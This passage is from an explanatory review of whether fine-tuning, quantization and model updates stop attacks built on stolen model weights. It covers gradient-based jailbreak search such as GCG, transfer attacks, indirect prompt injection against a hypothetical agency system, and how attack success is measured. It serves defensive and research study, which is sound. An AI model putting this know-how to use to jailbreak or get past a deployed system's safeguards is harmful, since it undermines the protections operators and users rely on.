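# Do fine-tuning, updates and model diversity defeat attacks built from stolen AI weights?

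## What does the thief hold, and how might the deployed system differ?

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and a fairly short program multiplies and adds them to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own hardware and watch every intermediate step. This makes the copy a very good practice target, because a thief can search it at leisure for inputs that make it fail, then send those inputs to the system that the owner still runs.

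The deployed system may have changed since the theft. Developers retrain their models, replace them with newer ones and add filters, and some researchers have proposed deliberately altering a model so that attacks built on an old copy stop working. How useful the stolen copy is for developing attacks depends on what changed and by how much.

### Weights, gradients and adversarial inputs

The main advantage of having the weights is that an attacker can compute the gradient directly. The gradient measures how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each part of an input would move the output. For an image, the attacker can compute this for all the pixels at once, whereas someone who can only send inputs and read answers has to estimate it by trial and error.

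The idea is easiest to see with images. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a study of leaked image classifiers, describes an attacker who starts with a picture $x$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the model label $x+\delta$ differently from $x$. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

Text is harder to attack because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which token swaps might help. The attacker's software tries the promising swaps and keeps the best. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method of this kind, searches for text that makes the model likely to begin its answer to a forbidden request by agreeing. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something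 it was trained to refuse.

Attack research classifies attackers by their access to the target system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and "query access" for one who can submit inputs and see the results. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a "no-box" case, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the target, not even a refusal. Someone who steals an old checkpoint has white-box access to that copy but may have no access to the deployed system.

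In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an input on a model they hold, the surrogate, and uses it against another model, the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts a strict version for image classifiers, in which the attacker sends nothing to the target while building the attack.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. Tan and colleagues describe it as ordinary training that starts from the base model's weights instead of random numbers. The new model is therefore a modified copy of the old one, and three common methods modify it in different ways.

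Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. The adapted model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000, or less than one per cent as many. Such an adapter can still change the model's behaviour a good deal. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training can update all the weights or only an adapter.

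### The stolen checkpoint and the agency

Suppose a thief copies a checkpoint, the model's weights saved on one date, from a developer's servers. Months later, a government agency is running a system descended from that checkpoint. The thief does not have the agency's version and knows only roughly what changed. The thief wants to make the agency's system misread a document, disclose something, or follow an instruction it should ignore.

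The theft is hypothetical, but customized government models already exist. In June 2025 Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced a custom set of models that agencies were already using, with access limited to people in classified environments. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reported that the developer had trained them to handle classified material and modified them to "refuse less" when working with it. Anthropic has also said that Claude is part of mission workflows on classified networks, through the contractor Palantir, and helps process large amounts of data there.

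A thief cannot simply open an account on a classified network. The hostile input would have to come from an insider, or arrive in material the system reads, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection. Either way, the thief may never learn whether the attack worked. Most published attacks assume easier conditions than these.

### From a new prompt to a new model

The agency's system could differ from the stolen checkpoint in at least six ways. This list runs from the shallowest change to the deepest:

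1. A system prompt: standing instructions that the operator places ahead of whatever the user types. The weights stay the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, count the system prompt among the settings of the target, alongside such things as how much randomness goes into its answers.
2. Filters and guard models. The weights still match the thief's copy, but the input or the answer now has to get past separate software, which the thief may not have stolen.
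3. Quantization. To save memory and money, the operator stores each weight with fewer digits, for instance 4 bits instead of 16. Every weight moves a little, and nobody has taught the model anything new.
4. Light fine-tuning: a short run of extra training on the agency's kind of document, often through an adapter.
5. Heavy post-training. The developer takes the same base model through a long programme of instruction, refusal training and reinforcement learning, perhaps repeating all of it from the start.
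6. A new base model, which the developer has trained from scratch. It may share a name, a team and much of its training data with the stolen one, but it inherits none of its weights.

These changes are ordered by how much of the thief's file survives in the deployed system, not by how well they protect it. A good guard model might stop more attacks than a light fine-tune does. Real deployments also combine several of these changes. Anthropic describes Claude Gov as "custom built", which could mean a light fine-tune, a heavy one or a separately trained model, and these are very different targets for an attacker.

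### What it means to invalidate an attack

The claim that an update "invalidates" a stolen model can mean different things. The weakest version is that an input the thief has already built and tested stops working. A stronger version is that the stolen weights no longer help the thief find a new input. The strongest is that the thief is now no better off than an outsider who never stole anything. People often cite evidence for the weakest version as if it supported the strongest.

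An attack built on one model may rarely work on a different one. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) used their own image classifiers to attack another that they could query but not inspect. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they tried to make the target assign each image the label it rated least likely. Only 3.4% of the inputs they built on their own models worked on the target.

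They then used the failed inputs as starting points for a search that repeatedly queries the target. The average number of queries per successful input fell from 18,797 to 14,430 with one search method and from 44,354 to 30,089 with another. Those averages include the few inputs that transferred directly, but the reductions are nearly the same without them (19,030 to 14,939, and 45,166 to 31,174). The searches succeeded on 98% to 100% of the images. The models were therefore still useful for the attack, even though most of the inputs made with them had failed on their own.

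The saving depended on how similar the surrogates were to the target. Suya and colleagues also attacked a target that had gone through adversarial training, which is training on attack inputs to resist them. With ordinary models as surrogates, the saving fell to 3.8% with one search method and 0.7% with the other. With adversarially trained surrogates, it rose to 20.5% and 32.1%. None of these surrogates was a stolen ancestor of its target. An ancestor would presumably do better, but this experiment did not test that.

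*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also found that surrogates can help, even when the target returns only its top label, without confidence scores. Its method uses the surrogates' gradients to help estimate the target's, and one version weights each surrogate by how well it fits. The paper reports that the method needed fewer queries than 11 earlier ones. Suya and colleagues had given up on using surrogate gradients after finding that those of their local and target models pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the later result adds another way an imperfect surrogate can help.

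All of this assumes that the attacker can query the target, often thousands of times. The thief may get no answers from the agency's system, and then can't use a failed input as the starting point for a search. The stolen weights could then help only if the thief can use them offline to find inputs that still work on the changed system.

An outsider without the weights can still build attacks on public models and transfer them to the target. *PubDef*, by Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, treats this as the realistic threat to a classifier whose weights are secret. In its layered defence, secrecy blocks white-box attacks, other measures catch repeated queries, and special training deals with transfer. Across 264 combinations of public model and attack method, the most effective cut the accuracy of the specially trained classifier from 96% to 89%, and that of an adversarially trained one from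 85% to 69%. Theft removes the secrecy layer, and the thief gains whatever the stolen copy achieves beyond results like these.

If the deployed model was fine-tuned from the stolen one, the stolen weights probably help an attacker, because Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks built on a model's own ancestor transfer to it better than those built on unrelated models. However, an attacker gains nothing by stealing an ancestor that is already public.

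### How researchers count success

Suppose the thief builds 100 prompts on the stolen checkpoint, and 40 of them work there. Of those 40, 30 also work on the agency's system, and so do 5 that had failed on the checkpoint. Someone holding the agency's actual weights would have managed 70. These invented results support four different headline figures:

| What the study reports | Calculation | Figure |
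|---|---|---|
| Success on the target | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| Success on the target, among prompts that worked on the source | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Success on both, among all prompts | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Success on the target, relative to a direct attack | 35 against 70 | 50% |

All four measures are used in some form. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the conditional figure (75% here) the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular measure. Tan and colleagues report joint success over all attempts (30% here) and call it the "transfer success rate". The survey also describes measures similar to the last row, which compare the effect of a surrogate's perturbation with that of one computed on the target itself.

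The choice between the joint and conditional figures matters most when the attack on the source gets stronger. If the thief improves the method so that 80 of 100 prompts work on the checkpoint and 60 of those carry over, the joint figure doubles to 60% while the conditional one stays at 75%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) prefers the conditional version because a joint rate mixes transfer with the quality of the attack and the accuracy of both models. The term "transfer rate" is best kept for the conditional figure. However, that figure doesn't show how often the attack works on the source, since an attack that works 4 times in 100 there and carries over 3 times also scores 75%.

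Two studies can use the same formula and still not be comparable if they allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and GCG 31%. The first method was scored as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, whereas GCG got a single response. A prompt that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

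Another reason is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that a study should expect to report is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right on 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two. A fine-tuned variant may well write differently from its parent, so this could distort a transfer study in either direction. A variant with training to refuse less brings a further trap: it may comply with a request that the parent would refuse, attack or no attack, and the raw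 success rate would credit the attacker with that.

Studies also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that many supposedly black-box attacks on image models rely on the target's training data or its number of categories, which inflates their transfer scores. These scores are too high for an outsider, but they could be more accurate for a thief, who may have some of that knowledge. For example, the size of a classifier's final layer reveals the number of categories.

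Small differences in attack success between models may also be due to chance. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested the same families of attack on a released classifier and several fine-tunes of it, including two that differed only in their random seed. Average success on a set of text-injection attacks was 31.2% for one and 29.5% for the other. The difference can be larger within a single attack family than in the average. Most studies of fine-tuned variants would need a second seed to tell whether a modest drop came from the fine-tuning or from chance.

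## Why would an attack survive fine-tuning at all?

An attack built on the stolen checkpoint can only work on the agency's system if the two models still share whatever the attack exploits. They often will, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and a short run usually doesn't change them much. Most of the base model's internal computation then survives in the fine-tuned model, including the parts the attacker has learned to exploit. By contrast, two models trained separately from scratch can do the same job with quite different internals.

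There is good evidence that a model's weights and internal features stay close to the original's after fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning is light. The inference that the two models therefore share weaknesses is much less well supported.

### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Some of the best measurements of how much fine-tuning changes a model's weights come from research on proving that one model descends from another. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, with six models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. Its weight-similarity score, where 1 means no difference, stayed above 0.996 for three models with between 5 million and 1.8 billion tokens of extra training. The score fell to 0.94 after 13 billion tokens, and to 0.53 and 0.51 after 500 billion and 700 billion. Training on hundreds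 of billions of tokens is closer to a second round of pretraining than to what an agency would do with its own documents.

The kind of fine-tuning matters as well as the amount. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke each weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. After full fine-tuning, the ten strongest directions almost always had a close match in the original matrix. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) added strong new directions that matched nothing in the original, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, these appeared with adapters of rank 256 and below, but not at rank 2,048 in the model trained on mathematics, where the adapter behaved much like full fine-tuning.

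The new directions also affected behaviour. When Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled them down, the model got better again at predicting text like its original training data and lost little of its new skill. LoRA models generally forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, but some settings made LoRA forget more, at nearly the same accuracy on the new task. Less forgetting might mean that a model also keeps more of the base model's weaknesses, but the experiments did not include attacks. The thief could therefore infer little from knowing only that the agency used an adapter.

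Reinforcement learning may change a model less than people often assume. *RL's Razor* (2025) is subtitled "Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less", where "online" means that the model trains on answers it has just produced. However, forgetting means losing old skills, and an attack usually exploits something else, such as a gap in the model's refusals. Training that rewards refusal could close that gap without affecting those skills. Zhang and colleagues also warn in *AttnDiff* that internal features can drift under preference optimization, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, often through reinforcement learning.

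### Comparing internal features

Weights are hard to compare because reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, can make the weight file look completely different without changing the network's outputs. Researchers often compare activations instead, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input.

The standard measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. The first step is to run the same inputs through both models and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives a table $X$ for the first model, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and a table $Y$ for the second. After subtracting the average from every column, the linear version of the measure is

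$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction is large when inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. The bottom keeps the result between 0 and 1. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, makes no difference to the score, and the two layers need not have the same number of neurons.

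Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, used CKA to compare Llama-2-7B with a range of its descendants, using 200 samples from a set of questions with known true and false answers. Matching layers scored 0.993 on average. Across all pairs of layers, the average was 0.959 for descendants and 0.236 for unrelated models. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the usual calculation drifts towards 1, even for random numbers, when there are far more neurons than inputs, as there are here (4,096 neurons and 200 inputs). The low scores for unrelated models make it unlikely that this bias explains the result, but the third decimal place probably isn't very reliable.

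Another test in *REEF* is more relevant to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the activations at layer 18 of Llama-2-7B, then applied it unchanged to other models. It was right about 80% of the time on fine-tuned descendants and about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on unrelated models. Rotating the activations would break such a classifier without changing CKA, so the descendants had kept this feature in roughly the same place. An attacker who has worked out which way to push the activations needs the feature to stay there.

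*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) came closer still to the attacker's question by measuring how models respond when an input changes. The researchers made 13 small, harmless edits to multiple-choice questions, recorded how the probabilities of the four answers moved, and compared the direction of these movements between models. Converted to a cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the average was about 0.93 between a model and its direct parent, 0.57 between other members of the same family and 0.06 across families. These averages come from the 25 questions on which both models in a pair reacted most strongly, and an attacker's edits are far from harmless. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if fine-tuning preserved a model's sensitivities.

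### A linear example

For example, a simple filter might score a document $x$ as $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a vector of weights with unit length, and block any document that scores below zero. The agency's variant uses slightly different weights $v$, also of unit length. A hostile document scores −1 on both, so the attacker has to raise its score by 1, which is the margin.

The most efficient way to do this on the stolen filter is to push the document in the direction of $w$. A push of distance $e$ raises the stolen filter's score by $e$ and the variant's by

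$$e\,(w\cdot v)=e\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of weights. Suppose the cosine is 0.95. With $e=1.20$, the variant's score rises by 1.14 and the document gets through. With $e=1.02$, it rises by only 0.97, and the variant blocks a document that the stolen copy would have passed. The attacker needs a push of at least $1/0.95$, or about 1.05. Attacks with some slack survive the fine-tuning and attacks that barely succeeded do not.

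A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, and it means that $v$ differs from $w$ by about 0.32, nearly a third of the length of either. So the weights can move quite a lot at little cost to the attacker. The cost does climb as the angle widens. If Zeng and colleagues' average cosines applied here, the attacker would need a push of about 1.1 for a direct descendant, 1.7 for another member of the family and 16 for an unrelated model. (Their cosines describe changes in answer probabilities, so this is only an illustration.)

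Fine-tuning can also change the margin. If it made the variant stricter, so that the document scored −1.5, the attacker would need a push of 1.58 at the same cosine. An agency could therefore stop the attack with a push of 1.20 without changing the model's directions.

### Gradient alignment and bumpy surfaces

The same reasoning applies to other classifiers if the push is small. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked with the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong, so the attacker wants to increase it. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the loss on the surrogate and $g$ the gradient on the target. A push of distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by approximately

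$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta .$$

An attacker with the target's own weights would achieve an effect of $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. The transferred attack therefore keeps a share of that effect equal to the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which the paper calls gradient alignment. The size of $g$ also matters and depends only on the target, so a target that reacts weakly to small changes is hard to attack from any surrogate.

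The third factor is how much the loss surface varies between training runs. Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogate repeatedly on different samples of the same kind of data and measured how much the loss at a given input changed. When it changes a lot, the search is likely to end on a bump specific to one surrogate, which the target may not share.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using models that ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks. They trained the surrogate and target on separate data. Attacks transferred better when the two models' gradients were more closely aligned. Simpler, smoother surrogates also produced attacks that transferred better on average than those from complex ones, even after training on only a fifth of the surrogate data. A stolen ancestor of the target should have well-aligned gradients,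 which would help a thief, but a large language model is hardly a simple, smooth surrogate. The experiments did not include any pairs in which one model was a fine-tuned copy of the other.

Their paper also distinguishes attackers who look for the smallest change that works from those who look for the most confident mistake they can cause within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The second kind of attack transfers better, as the linear example would suggest, but it makes a larger change, which is easier to notice.

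### Where deep networks depart from the linear picture

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a deep network's gradient changes as the input moves, so two models can agree at the start of a long search and disagree by the end. The shape of the loss surface around the finished attack therefore matters too. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that image attacks tend to transfer better when they sit in a flat region of the surrogate's loss, where a small shift in any direction changes little. Flatness is another kind of slack, because even an attack with a high score on the stolen copy could fail if it sits on a narrow peak that a light fine-tune shifts.

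Attacks built on a surrogate sometimes beat direct attacks in practice, although the formula also implies that they can't, since a cosine can't exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues saw this when they corrupted training data, and they note that others had seen it with altered inputs. Their explanation is that searching on a smooth surrogate can avoid poor local optima where a search on the rougher target could get stuck.

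Models can share a weakness even when one of them has no gradient. Attacks built on other classifiers worked well against random forests, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. In one tree, Demontis and colleagues found a test of whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack had also slightly changed nearly every other pixel, so it was bound to cross some threshold. On the malware data the attack could change only a few features, and the forests resisted it much better.

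The linear approximation is less reliable for text, because swapping a token changes the input by a jump rather than a small step. Because a language model writes one token at a time, a modest shift in probabilities can also change the first word of an answer and everything after it. Finally, the search for an attack can fit quirks of the exact copy of the model it runs on, which defenders may be able to exploit by replacing a leaked version.

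### From similar representations to shared weaknesses

Some researchers studying transfer risk use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar two models' internal representations are. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses it to compare image classifiers. The intuition is that if two models represent an input similarly, the same input should mislead both.

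Some theory supports this for the simplest kind of fine-tuning, in which a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved an upper bound on the harm an attack can do to such a classifier. The bound depends on how far the attack can move the frozen network's output and on the size of the final layer's weights. An attack that hardly moves the frozen features therefore can't do much damage. An attack that moves them a lot may still do little, because the final layer may be insensitive to the direction in which they moved. In the six image experiments that the paper tabulates without extra regularization, the bound was between 12 and 55 times the measured harm.

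Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, attacked features that many image systems share. These systems use CLIP, a public model that links pictures with text, as their first stage. The researchers looked for small changes to an image that distort CLIP's internal features as much as possible, whatever the later stages do with them. The resulting images disrupted systems for tasks as different as captioning and finding objects. This is good evidence that an attack on inherited features can carry over, but an attack that depends on a finer detail of the base model, rather than on maximum distortion, might not work as well.

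*AttnDiff*, by Zhang and colleagues, allows a more direct check. It reports both CKA and a ProFlingo score for the six descendants of Llama-2-7B. ProFlingo builds adversarial trigger text on the original model and tries it on the suspected copy.

| Descendant | Extra training, in tokens | CKA with Llama-2-7B | ProFlingo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.24 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.52 |
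| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.42 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.28 |
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.20 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.14 |

The ProFlingo scores in the paper are all multiples of 0.02, so each may be the fraction of 50 triggers that still work. If so, most of the triggers failed on five of the six models, even though CKA was almost perfect for all six. The finance model is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks survive because fine-tuning changes a model little. It had by far the least extra training and its weights had barely moved, yet it scored less than half as much as Vicuna.

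The three models with the highest CKA also had the highest trigger scores, in the same order, so the small differences in CKA might still be meaningful. But pruned models, which have had seemingly unimportant weights deleted, don't fit this pattern. Three lightly pruned copies of Llama-2-7B had CKA scores of 0.9985 to 0.9991, as high as Vicuna's or higher, but trigger scores of only 0.12 to 0.18. Another pair of models had a CKA of just 0.67 and a trigger score of 0.14, the same as Llemma's.

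These triggers were fingerprints, and an attacker who designed triggers to tolerate more change in the model might do better. Even so, a CKA of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that attack text will transfer.

One reason is that CKA pays most attention to whatever varies most. Imagine two models with two internal features each, where the first feature has 100 times the variance of the second. The models share the first feature exactly, and their second features have nothing to do with each other. Their CKA is

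$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+1^2}\approx 0.9999.$$

An attack that works through the second feature of one model would not affect the other, but you could not tell this from the score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives the general rule that a component's effect on CKA depends on the square of its variance. Adversarial inputs are small by design, so they may well work through low-variance features like this one.

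CKA is also insensitive to small changes of every kind. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows that the drop in CKA depends on the square of the size of the change. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations, a 5% change lowers the score by at most about 0.005. A score of 0.995 is therefore consistent with changes of 5% or more, and adversarial inputs often succeed with smaller changes.

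Low CKA scores aren't reliable evidence of safety either. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function while their CKA tends to zero, because one has duplicates of some features. An attack that works on one would work equally well on the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that started with two identical sets of activations. Moving the activations for a single input in one set reduced their CKA almost to zero, but made the categories no harder to separate.

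Other methods compare networks by what their features do. In model stitching, researchers connect the front of one network to the back of another and see whether the result still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ considerably from the similarity measured this way. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes judging a similarity measure by how well it tracks a concrete difference in behaviour. Attack transfer would be a suitable behaviour to use, and measuring both it and CKA across a large set of fine-tuned models would show how useful CKA is to an attacker or a defender.

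Gradient alignment is closer to the mechanism, but calculating it requires the agency's current weights, which the developer has and the thief doesn't. Demontis and colleagues point out that the calculation is quick because it doesn't require simulating an attack. But the gradient is such a rough guide for a language model that the developer would do better to build attacks on the old checkpoint and run them against the new system.

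## How often do attacks made on a base model work on its fine-tuned variants?

Several research groups have built attacks on a public base model, in place of a stolen checkpoint, and tried them on fine-tuned versions of that model. The success rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%, and one paper contains both extremes.

Success rates vary partly because attackers have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. A thief who only wants the agency's system to misread a document could use an untargeted attack. Making the system disclose something or follow a planted instruction takes a targeted attack, which is harder. The high untargeted success rates in the image studies are therefore a poor guide to how often these more worrying attacks would work.

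### Image classifiers with copied layers

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, measured how well attacks transfer when a developer retrains more or fewer of a model's layers. They called the base model the teacher and the fine-tuned one the student. To make a student, the developer copies all the teacher's layers except the last and adds a new last layer for the student's own categories. The developer then freezes some of the copied layers, so their weights can't change, and trains the rest.

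The attack exploits the frozen layers. Suppose the attacker wants the student to mistake one person's photograph for another's. They alter the first photograph slightly until it produces nearly the same activations as the second at a chosen layer of the teacher. If the student has kept that layer and all the earlier ones frozen, it computes the same activations as the teacher. If the match were perfect, the student's later layers would receive identical inputs for the two photographs and would give them the same label, however those layers had been trained. Real matches are only approximate, because the change must be too slight to notice.

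Wang and colleagues tried this on four students. They made 1,000 attempts of each kind on each student, using images that it had classified correctly:

| Student's task | Copied layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

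The attack succeeded much less often on students with fewer frozen layers, but the students also differed in their tasks and in how much an image could be changed, and they did not all share a teacher. Comparing layers within a single student avoids these differences. In the traffic sign student, the attack worked best when it targeted layer 10, the last frozen layer, and worse when it targeted deeper layers, which the student had retrained.

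Attacks that targeted too shallow a layer also failed. On faces, targeted success stayed above 88% for layers 13 to 15 but dropped to 1.2% for layer 10 and below, where the activations are hard to imitate with a small change. A thief who doesn't know which layers the agency retrained could easily pick the wrong one. The 100% untargeted success rate for irises is weaker evidence, because it stayed close to 100% whichever layer the attack used. Wang and colleagues found the iris model so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance could make it fail.

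An ordinary white-box attack, which looks for changes that make the teacher choose a wrong category, did much worse. Fewer than 0.3% of the resulting images fooled the students, including those that kept 15 of the teacher's 16 layers. So a student can inherit nearly all of its teacher's weights and still be safe from an attack that depends on the one layer it replaced.

Developers can't always retrain more layers, because doing so can reduce accuracy. Full retraining cut the face student's accuracy from 98.55% (with 15 layers frozen) to 75.85%, though it raised the flower student's from 43.63% to 95.59%. When the face student had 50 training images per face instead of 90, unfreezing two more layers cut its accuracy to 19.1%. An agency with few documents of its own might also have to keep most of the layers that the thief can study.

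### Vision transformers

Despite the flower result, *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to doubt that retraining every layer solves the problem. Its experiments use vision transformers, a newer kind of image model that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The attack alters a picture until the base model's activations point in a very different direction from the original ones, and it targets the layers where this is easiest.

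Researchers built attacks on three base models pretrained in different ways, then tested them on variants fine-tuned for ten datasets. The average error rate under attack was 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% with LoRA and 95.3% with AdaptFormer, another type of adapter. An earlier attack, which adds the same pattern to every picture, reached only 50.7%, 63.2% and 66.5% respectively. The choice of attack therefore affected the error rate more than the choice of fine-tuning method.

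These rates count every mistake on the test set, including those the model would have made on unaltered pictures. On a dataset with ten equally common categories, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so a 90% error rate means the attack has made the classifier no more accurate than guessing, but not that the attacker can choose its answer. Wang and colleagues used only images that the student had classified correctly, so their 37% for flowers is not directly comparable with the 93% here.

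Zheng and colleagues conclude that adapters leave a model more exposed to attack than full fine-tuning does, because the pretrained weights stay fixed. That makes sense, but in tests of their own attack, the evidence comes mostly from one of the three base models. Error rates on that model's variants averaged 88.1% after full fine-tuning and 94.3% with LoRA adapters. About two thirds of the gap comes from a single dataset of house-number pictures, SVHN, where the error rate was 37% after full fine-tuning and 78% with LoRA. For another base model the order is reversed, with 96.4% after full fine-tuning and 95.8% with LoRA.

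Model size and adversarial pretraining had larger effects. Across four datasets, the average error rate was 93% for fully fine-tuned variants of a small transformer and 75% for those of a large one. When the base model had been pretrained to resist attack inputs, the error rate stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% with LoRA. LoRA's error rate was nearly ten points higher here, although both methods gave similar accuracy on clean pictures.

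A developer can therefore pass on both the robustness and the weaknesses of a base model to its variants. A well-hardened checkpoint may be less useful to a thief, even one with full access to its weights.

### Systems built on a shared image encoder

Hu and colleagues tried their CLIP-distorting pictures on more than 20 systems and measured how well each still worked. Two of the systems, which label the regions of a picture, each came in a smaller and a larger version, with CLIP encoders of different sizes. The researchers built one set of attacks on an encoder of the smaller size.

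The smaller versions kept 11% and 12% of their normal scores under these attacks, and the larger ones kept 25% and 35%. Attacks built with the right encoder clearly worked better, but those built with a related encoder still removed most of the models' normal scores. A thief may therefore still get some value from a stolen component that isn't quite the one the agency uses.

The attacks also did more damage to systems that relied more on what they had inherited from CLIP. Object detectors kept an average of 29% of their normal performance on categories from their training and 14% on new categories, where they rely more on CLIP's knowledge. Systems that answer questions about pictures kept 67%. Hu and colleagues suggest that these systems often guess the answer from the wording of the question and pay less attention to the picture. If so, an agency's system might tolerate a hostile image fairly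 well when it has other evidence.

All these attacks were untargeted. The scores measure how much performance a system lost, so a system that keeps 29% of its score has not necessarily failed on 71% of the pictures.

### Text classifiers

For text, the most direct figures come from models the public had already fine-tuned and shared. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 45,688 classifiers from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and worked out which descended from which. They chose ten pairs of a parent and its fine-tuned child, and ran six published attacks using 100 texts from each of four datasets.

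On average, 78.57% of the samples that succeeded against the parent also succeeded against the child, which is a transfer rate in the strict sense. (The paper's introduction gives 71.3% for what seems to be the same quantity.) As a baseline, Qin and colleagues report that attacks using ordinary samples from the datasets succeeded against the child 58.24% of the time. Knowing what had worked on the parent therefore added about 20 percentage points, which is a better estimate of what the thief gains than 78.57%.

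Even this may overstate how often attacks carry over. The paper describes taking "an original sample" that had succeeded against the parent and checking whether it also succeeded against the child. That could mean reusing the altered text, as the thief would have to do, or running a fresh attack on the child from the same starting text. If the attack was fresh, the figure would show that some texts remain easy to attack after fine-tuning, which a thief with no access to the child couldn't exploit.

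Some model pairs were also a poor fit for the test data. The four datasets contain English reviews of films and products, but one pair classified Japanese text and another detected signs of suicidal intent. Such models could easily give a wrong answer even without an attack.

Fine-tuning often made the classifiers easier to attack. In the eight pairs based on BERT, a widely used language model, the attack success rate rose by an average of 16.84 percentage points from parent to child. It fell in the two pairs based on Electra, a model that learns during pretraining to spot replaced words. Qin and colleagues suspect that this pretraining prepares Electra for attacks that make similar replacements. Two pairs are too few to establish that, but the BERT results show that a variant can be easier to attack than the checkpoint it came from, which matters if that checkpoint is stolen.

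### Chat models

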